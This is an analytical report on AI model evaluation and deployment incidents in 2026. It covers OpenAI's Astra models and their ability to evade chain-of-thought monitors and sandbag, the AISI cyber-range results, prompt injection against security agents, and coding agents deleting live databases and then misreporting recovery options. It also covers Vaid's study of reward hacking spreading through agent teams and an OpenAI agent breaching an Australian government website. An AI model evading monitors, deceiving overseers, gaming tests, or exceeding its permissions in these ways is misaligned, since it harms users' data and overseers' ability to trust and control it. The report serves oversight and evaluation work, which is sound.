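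OpenAI also reported a finding that affects how far its tests can be trusted. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without getting caught, and it sometimes escaped detection when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI notes that Astra did this under instruction and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, OpenAI released Astra with monitoring as a second line of defence on the same day it disclosed that the model could sometimes evade such monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, but readers may reasonably wonder how bad it would have had to be to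 stop the launch.

Outside groups examined Astra before its release. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report dated the day of the launch, lists evaluations of the model's alignment by AISI and by Apollo Research, an evaluation group. It also lists AISI's evaluation of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. These are the right subjects for an outside check because OpenAI's own results on them were mixed.

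### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan because of problems in internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said that it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

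News outlets disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Thomas Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model. The reported faults concerned the model's conduct rather than its hacking skill. But the two are hard to separate in a model as capable as Astra, because an agent that ignores limits is far more dangerous if it can also break into other people's systems.

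OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. OpenAI reportedly expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, and it was preparing for a stock market listing. It would have had every reason to launch if its safety tests were only for show.

The decision still rested with OpenAI, which ran the tests, set "the bar" and judged that the model had missed it. If its managers had judged otherwise, GPT-6.1 Astra could have gone on sale in October. OpenAI confirmed the news only after the Journal reported it, so it is hard to know whether the company would have disclosed it unprompted. The confirmation also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, amid pressure on the industry over misuse of its models. OpenAI therefore had a reason to look careful, though that does not make the decision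 insincere.

Both readings are right. The shelving is some evidence that OpenAI was willing to act in September 2026, but it provides much less assurance about the next model, or about a developer with less money and a closer competitor. Outsiders also can't judge how strict OpenAI's standard is from one rejected model, because they don't know how many others narrowly passed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. To judge whether it had fixed the problem, an outsider would need results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, preferably including some that OpenAI's engineers had not seen while making the repairs.

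### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Zero Energy test

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated both Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to approved security users in Daybreak, and continued to monitor them (Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)).

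AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model from November 10 to 13, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI published the results on December 1, two weeks after the model's release. It is less certain when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market since September.

The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attack and defence. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route deliberately left for models to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra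 solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI gave the models only the goal of taking control of the company's research systems.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and several headlines cited that run instead of the median. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

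Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78% on this network (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But all the runs used the same network. Like the 16 variations of each ChatGPT Health case, they provide much less evidence about any other, and real networks differ from Zero Energy in ways that matter:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public product.
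- The range had automated defences but no security staff or AI watching for intruders and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after already getting a foothold.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search through.

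Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that one built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The models might have done better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding them, and AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time.

The setup error matters most for OpenAI's rating, because the second condition for Critical concerns attacks from start to finish and the error let the models skip part of the start. AISI still concluded that the results support the rating. This seems reasonable, because the models had to work out the rest of the attack by themselves and OpenAI had other evidence under the first condition. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network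 and another inside it.

### What the outside test could change

AISI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra ended four days before the launch, which left OpenAI little time to respond to unexpected findings. Such findings were unlikely, because OpenAI had already rated the previous Astra model Critical. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched the model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. It is unclear whether AISI's findings prompted any of these safeguards.

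The speed of the test is still encouraging. Preparing the range took five months, but AISI then tested a new model in four days for roughly $2,000 in model usage (12 × $168). An independent assessment delays a release much less if the assessor builds the test before the model arrives. But a range on which every run succeeds can't distinguish between stronger models, so AISI will have to keep building harder ranges.

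A more serious gap is that the test measured how dangerous the model was, while the decision to release it depended on the safeguards. OpenAI already accepted that GPT-6.2 Astra was dangerous without them. Outsiders have helped the company look for ways around its models' refusals, but OpenAI itself judged the combined protections sufficient. The day after the launch, it described those protections in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains models in environments with no internet connection, and it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). These precautions are sensible, especially after the Hugging Face incident, but the description of them comes from OpenAI itself.

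AISI could test the release decision more directly by rerunning Zero Energy on the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the safeguards on and skilled testers trying to get around them. A second series of runs could use a Daybreak account, where the model refuses less and safety depends more on monitoring. If OpenAI's monitors stopped every run early, that would support the release much more strongly than another demonstration of what the model can do without them.

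## Security teams that give detection and response to AI

OpenAI offers its strongest cyber models only to approved defenders, but any organisation can buy AI that does much of a security team's daily work. In July, Microsoft launched its first cyber-focused model and a system of AI agents for security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack (Poireault, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives*). Each organisation decides for itself whether to buy the agents, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model.

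Security operations centers (SOCs) turn to AI mainly because they get more alerts than their staff can read. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. Those figures probably come from a vendor and may not be typical. The research firm Gartner expects 70% of SOCs to pilot AI agents but only 15% to see results, according to *Gartner* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article sponsored by a company that sells such agents.

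### What a team hands over

| Task | Access the AI needs | If it misses an attack | If it raises a false alarm or acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Reading alerts and closing them | The intruder stays and nobody looks again | Analysts waste time and start ignoring its warnings |
| Investigating | Searching logs, files and email across the organisation | A wrong all-clear ends the inquiry | Staff pursue an innocent colleague or program |
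| Isolating machines | Cutting off computers and locking accounts | The attack spreads | A hospital ward or factory loses a working system |
| Finding and patching flaws | Reading source code and changing live software | The flaw stays open | A bad patch breaks the service |

A wrongly closed alert can stay hidden until the intruder does damage, whereas staff notice a wrongly isolated machine within minutes because somebody can't work. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that, in live scans, security software had already marked 51% of the infected computers as dealt with. This figure, too, is probably a vendor's, but the danger is real because an AI that trusts such a label will close the alert as well.

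Detection and response require privileges that would be useful to an attacker. The AI has to read data from the whole organisation to spot an intruder, and it has to be able to shut down programs and lock people out to stop one. Software with that much access can do great harm even when nobody is attacking it. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. AI did not cause that outage, but an AI agent with similar access could cause another.

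A security AI also has to read material from attackers, such as emails and malware. Attackers can hide instructions for the AI there, a technique called prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In another scenario, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to change files everywhere.

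### What a 99% accurate filter misses

Real attacks are rare compared with alerts, which limits what even an accurate filter can do. For example, a hypothetical security operations center gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. Its AI filter correctly classifies 99% of the real attacks and 99% of the harmless alerts.

- Real attacks missed: 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days
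- Harmless alerts wrongly flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day

The filter cuts the number of alerts analysts have to read from 10,000 to about 110 and raises the share that are real from 0.1% to 9%. But it also dismisses about three real attacks a month, and one may be enough to cause a serious breach.

A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between a good filter and a useless one:

| Invented filter | Overall accuracy | Real attacks missed | Harmless alerts flagged |
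|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every alert | 99.9% | 10 a day | None |
| Right about 99% of each kind | 99% | 1 every 10 days | 100 a day |
| Right about 99.9% of each kind | 99.9% | 1 every 100 days | 10 a day |

A buyer therefore needs to know the rate of missed attacks, the rate of false alarms, and how common real attacks are. The Hacker News puts the share of AI-related alerts that are genuine at 5.8%. If that share applied here, 86% of the alerts flagged by the 99% filter would be genuine.

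The team could try to measure the misses itself by rereading some of the alerts that the filter dismissed. If analysts reread 100 of the roughly 9,890 alerts dismissed each day, they would find a missed attack about once every 2.7 years. Independent testers use the much quicker method of staging attacks and seeing which ones the product catches.

### MITRE's evaluations

The best-known tests come from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs some security programmes for the US government. Its ATT&CK framework catalogues real attackers' techniques. Every year since 2019, MITRE has tested vendors' products with simulated attacks that copy the methods of real hacking groups. The testers record what each product detects and whether it raises false alarms. In 2024 they also began recording how many alerts each product produces, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection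 Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

MITRE (2025) publishes the results but does not rank the vendors, and its experts work with the vendors during the tests. According to SC Media, the 2025 round imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-backed group Mustang Panda, and tested attacks on cloud systems for the first time. Vendors choose whether to take part, and in at least one earlier round they paid for the evaluations, according to CIO Influence.

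The number of vendors taking part in MITRE's test fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three gave much the same reason, that they wanted to put their resources into their products. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that the test takes a lot of work. He also conceded that his team may have made it too hard that year, and that a forum where vendors helped set the test's goals had lapsed.

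Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, gave a harsher explanation, saying the tests had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of security. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said in its withdrawal statement that its product had detected 100% of the techniques in the previous two rounds. A company with that record has little to gain from a harder test, whatever its reasons for leaving.

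Perfect scores also deserve some suspicion. CrowdStrike, which stayed in, advertises "100% real-time protection" in the 2025 round. SecurityWeek quotes a warning that vendors who claim 100% are probably showing only the results that suit them, using settings unrealistic in ordinary use, or treating the evaluation as a contest. CrowdStrike also reports no false alarms in a test with harmless activity. That is a good result, but false alarms have to be very rare when there are thousands of harmless alerts a day. A tester would need about 30,000 harmless events without a false alarm to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, by the same rule as for a clean record in Utah's trial.

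### The new British test

On September 15, 2026, the British testing company SE Labs announced a programme called PIVOT. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined. Microsoft and SentinelOne were not among the vendors named. Palo Alto Networks' return to outside testing suggests that it objected to MITRE's test in particular, or to that test's timing.

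SE Labs' hackers have been imitating state-backed and criminal groups since July. They carry each attack through from the first break-in to the theft or destruction of data, so buyers can tell whether a product stopped an intruder or only detected one. SE Labs does not tell vendors which groups it is imitating until testing ends. In the pilot, vendors could not change their products during the test except through updates that all customers receive, according to SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot*. This makes it harder to do well by using special settings.

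The pilot's results stayed private, but SE Labs has promised to publish the full programme's results in January 2027, even if they embarrass a vendor. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before it is published. Until publication, PIVOT can't help anyone choose a product.

### Does anyone test the AI itself?

Both programmes test the whole product. CrowdStrike says that AI agents contributed to its 2025 MITRE results, but a high score could also mean that older parts of the product made up for the AI's mistakes. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* lists what PIVOT measures: what a product prevents and detects, how far the attacker gets, and what defenders can learn afterwards. Neither it nor the published accounts of MITRE's 2025 round mention a separate score for the AI's errors or for its resistance to planted instructions. Buyers therefore have no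 independent figure from either programme for how often the AI wrongly closes an alert, or how easily an attacker can get it to do so.

Testers could add both measurements without building a new laboratory. They could run each attack with the AI component on and then off, and compare the results. They could also repeat the attack after planting a message in a log file that the activity is an authorised drill and the AI should close the alert.

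MITRE and Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology will also hold a 24-hour contest on December 16 and 17 in which teams attack AI agents that handle workplace email, according to Security NEXT's *NICTとMITRE、AIエージェントの脆弱性探索競技を12月に開催* (2026). The teams will try to make the agents misbehave or give up protected information. The contest is separate from MITRE's product evaluations, but its results should interest SOCs because security agents read email too.

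### The PHP audits

There is better evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites by some estimates, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on almost any PHP server without logging in. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Google's Wiz team independently found both flaws weeks later, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. One bug was two years old and had stumped human developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, but the researchers turned it into working attacks within two weeks.

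People could check this work without trusting the AI, because a working attack proves that a flaw exists, and PHP's own maintainers led the work on the fixes. Sorting alerts offers no such proof. When the AI closes an alert, nothing happens at first, whether the alert was harmless or real. Success at finding flaws is therefore weak evidence that a SOC can leave its alerts to AI.

Calif was also more modest about the result than OpenAI, which presented it as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model can yet find every bug from simple prompts. The audits are evidence of what experts can do with AI, but they can't show how much the AI added without a comparison to equally skilled people working without it. A controlled study of SOC analysts would likewise need to give two groups the same staged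 attacks, let only one group use the AI, and compare their missed attacks, false alarms and speed.

Calif used only generally available models and no special tools. This is encouraging for defenders with small budgets, but also means a capable criminal could have run the same search.

Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with maintainers and security companies to prepare the fixes and other protections. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) calls the process a model of cooperation in some ways, but reports that it broke down at the end, when the companies failed to keep the flaws secret until the release. The EU's and Britain's cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites became unavailable. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass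 attacks remain elusive* (2026), attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers by October 26, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

### What the cyber agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate published its guidance on May 1, 2026. Two American agencies, CISA (2026) and the National Security Agency (NSA), co-wrote it with the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. An NSA paper from May 2025, which the guidance lists as further reading, covered the narrower subject of protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI.

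The agencies' basic rule is that organisations should use AI agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out most of what vendors sell to SOCs. Company email is sensitive, and disconnecting a server is not a low-risk task. But the agencies also acknowledge that agents are already at work in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of their advice is for organisations that go ahead:

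- Give each agent only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire.
- Require a person's approval before any action that is high-impact or hard to undo, and don't let the agent decide which actions those are.
- Keep agents from changing logs, and hold any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.
- Increase an agent's independence in stages, and be ready to reverse the last step.

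The agencies say that current evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. They say such gaps make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

Waiting for human approval gives an automated attack more time, but how much this matters depends on the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra needed more than five hours to take over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, so an analyst who approved an isolation within ten minutes would probably have been fast enough. But an intruder who already controls an administrator's account might need only moments to start destroying files.

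A SOC could therefore let the AI disconnect an office laptop on its own, since reconnecting it is easy, but require a call to the analyst on duty before it cuts off a hospital's medication records. But if the hypothetical SOC's 99% filter isolated a laptop for every alert it flagged, it would needlessly interrupt about 100 people a day. To reduce that to one, it would have to be right about 99.99% of harmless alerts, so the team should demand much stronger evidence for isolating a machine than for flagging an alert.

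## Coding agents with access to live company systems

A coding agent, which can write and run software, may have access to the database where a company keeps its customers' records. A deletion there is much harder to undo than a security agent wrongly cutting off a laptop, which a colleague can reconnect within minutes. Two small companies lost their live data this way, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026, although both eventually got it back.

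### The Replit deletion

Replit sells an online service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes an app in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. He chose the service himself. Replit advertised itself as "The safest place for vibe coding", according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and his first prototype had impressed him. Published accounts mention no outside check of the agent.

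The agent could change the live database directly because, as SaaStr explains, Replit apps then used a single database for both development and live data. Lemkin had not realised this. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). During the freeze, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had earlier been warned eleven times in capital letters not to change the code. In The Register's account, those warnings seem to concern a different fault, a database of 4,000 people the agent had invented.

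The agent then correctly told Lemkin that it had run commands without permission, which it called "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune (2025). It also told him that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was nine days old. It wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. A model generates this kind of explanation after the event, so the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

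The agent made a more harmful error when it told Lemkin that Replit could not roll back a database and that every version had been destroyed. He tried the rollback anyway, and on July 19 he reported that it had worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation had described a rollback that included database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. On July 20, Lemkin posted that there was no way to enforce a freeze on such a service, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again.

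Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* (Sawers, 2025) reports that the planning mode had launched by October 1. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot modify the original, and that users must approve database changes when they publish an app. Users can also restore live data to a point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their price plan.

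These changes are better than an instruction to the agent because they still work when it disobeys. Replit took longer to deal with some older apps. When a user copied an app, the original, the copy and their published versions could all end up sharing one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion.

### The PocketOS deletion

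PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how a coding agent erased the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. (The deletion probably happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.)

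The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when its login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem, without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live data, according to bubbles.town. Railway did not require confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so a single command erased both in nine seconds.

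PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data. It later restored everything from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*, and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statement.

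Crane blames Cursor's agent, Railway's system and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". His criticism of Railway seems fair, and Railway's change of policy suggests it partly agreed. But PocketOS also contributed to the accident. Someone had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read, and the company had not made a backup outside the volume for three months.

### Three causes

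Both deletions required a mistake by the model, broader permissions than the task needed, and the absence of a safeguard that would have stopped or quickly reversed the damage.

| Cause | Replit | PocketOS | Who could have found it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | Deleted data during a freeze, then wrongly ruled out recovery | Deleted a storage volume to get past a login problem | An assessor of the model |
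| Excessive permissions | The agent could change live data while building the app | A token for web domains could delete live data | An assessor of Replit's or Railway's product; only a check of PocketOS would have found the token in the stray file |
| No approval step or tested backup | No approval before deletion; the customer did not know that rollback worked | No confirmation; recent backups in the same volume as the data | An assessor of the product for the missing approval; the customer for the backups |

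An assessor could test for the model's error in a simulated company. The agent would get a routine task, an obstacle, a rule against deleting anything and, in an unrelated file, an access token with broad permissions. After several hundred varied runs, the assessor would know roughly how often the agent broke the rule and whether it reported the damage accurately.

Even an excellent assessment result would leave considerable risk. If an agent takes a destructive step without permission once in 10,000 tasks, a company that gives it 12,500 tasks a year (50 on each of 250 working days) has a 71% chance of at least one such step that year (1 − 0.9999¹²⁵⁰⁰). The step could delete a scratch file or the customer database, depending on what the agent can access, which an assessor of the model cannot know.

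Replit's shared database was a feature of the product, so an outside assessor could have found it without examining Lemkin's app. The stray token and old backup were specific to PocketOS, whose staff could have found both by listing every credential the agent could read, checking what each one allowed and trying to restore a backup. These checks take some skill but do not require the model developer's cooperation. Lemkin could also have learned from a single practice restore that the agent was wrong about rollback.

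Companies have an incentive to emphasise causes of an incident other than their own product. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage in part of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in December 2025 by choosing to "delete and re-create" a computing environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon disputed this and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It stressed that the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

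The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Amazon's reply implies. If Kiro did choose to delete the environment, it chose badly, and the misconfigured access controls let the deletion go ahead. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the Financial Times' sources also said the AI's work had not gone through the approval that a human's normally would. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is a sensible remedy whichever account is right.

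### What agent developers disclose

A company choosing an agent would want to see safety results for the whole product as well as the model inside it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows how rarely developers publish either. Staufer and colleagues recorded the following for its 30 agents as of December 31, 2025:

| What developers had made public | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
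| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| Documented outside testing | 3 (Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI Codex) |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Use of a sandbox or other isolated environment | 9 |
| No documented way to stop the agent | 4 |

Four agents in the AI Agent Index have their own published safety evaluations, according to the index's website. All four are among the 13 most autonomous agents, and the other nine in that group have none. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index excludes tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, so it is an imperfect guide to the coding market.

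Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers and regulators may get "false assurance" from documents that describe only the model. The risk to PocketOS came from Anthropic's model, Cursor's tools, Railway's permissions and PocketOS's own files together. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the only agent in the index with public information in all eight safety categories. Crane could not have learned from that information what would happen when a Claude model ran inside another company's product with access to his tokens.

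### A company that doubled its output

Two accidents can't show how often coding agents cause damage, because uneventful use goes unreported. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from a software company that wanted to double its engineers' output with AI. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting them. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

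The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which is good evidence that coding agents do not inevitably fill a company's software with changes that have to be undone. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by a factor of between about 1.5 and 2.09, although AI may not explain all of that gain.

But the number of reversals can grow even when their share stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's reversals rose 1.4-fold while pull requests as a whole rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, and the researchers could not tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones. They had no measure of outages or other incidents, and they describe the company as an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

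The share of pull requests that received any human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests meanwhile grew 3.1-fold, so roughly nine times as many went without human review as before (3.1 × 0.32 ÷ 0.11). The figures show no sudden loss of quality, but problems that build up slowly could appear later.

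The study supports letting agents write code when the company can inspect and reverse each change. Pull requests provide an approval step, and version history provides a backup. Lemkin's and Crane's agents could change live data without going through any such process. If an agent at the company had deleted a database, the deletion would not have appeared in the reversal figures.

### From one agent to a team

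Companies increasingly use several agents that read and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a group. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 20,111 agent sessions across 17 experiments with six commercial models, mostly OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

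Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent could write code that returned whatever answer the faulty test expected. In some experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. These are results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments:

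| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence stating that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

A low rate of cheating in single agents can therefore lead to a high rate in a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.93¹⁶). Once an automated check accepts that cheat and the others see it, most of them copy it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

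The 44% figure complicates the comparison between one agent and many, because it comes from agents working alone. Adding a single sentence about how the system accepts work raised their cheating sixfold. An assessor who left that sentence out would have got a misleading result even for a company that planned to use only one agent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents each and planted one cheater in every network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

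The choice of model mattered greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safe in every team. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These experiments are a good reason to test teams of agents, but their results are a poor estimate of how often real teams cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with tests that no honest solution could pass. Companies sometimes have faulty tests too, but most of their tests presumably accept a correct answer.

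Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work, and that companies mark code as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. That label also affects how well warnings from honest agents work. After an agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of its teammates cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had marked it as accepted. The company that deploys the agents decides what they can see and what counts as accepted, so a developer would have to test its model under each customer's arrangements to know how a team would behave.

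## OpenAI's research agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal

Lemkin and Crane chose to let a coding agent near their data, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into one of the agency's websites while looking for a statistic. OpenAI had not released the model behind the agent and did not intend to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the break-in as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

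### What the agent reached

During training and evaluation, OpenAI gives its models research questions that they are supposed to answer from published information. One question was how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI explained this in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which Gibson quotes at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

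The agent had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website, and got into non-public parts of it. There it ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, source code and aggregate statistics (totals for groups of people). ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters the agent "didn't accept no for an answer".

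OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. Albanese said in September that nobody believed the agent had reached personal information or the rest of the agency's network, although a forensic investigation was still under way. This is plausible because, he said, the site holds only non-sensitive information. The subheading of *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) is therefore misleading when it refers to "health care records".

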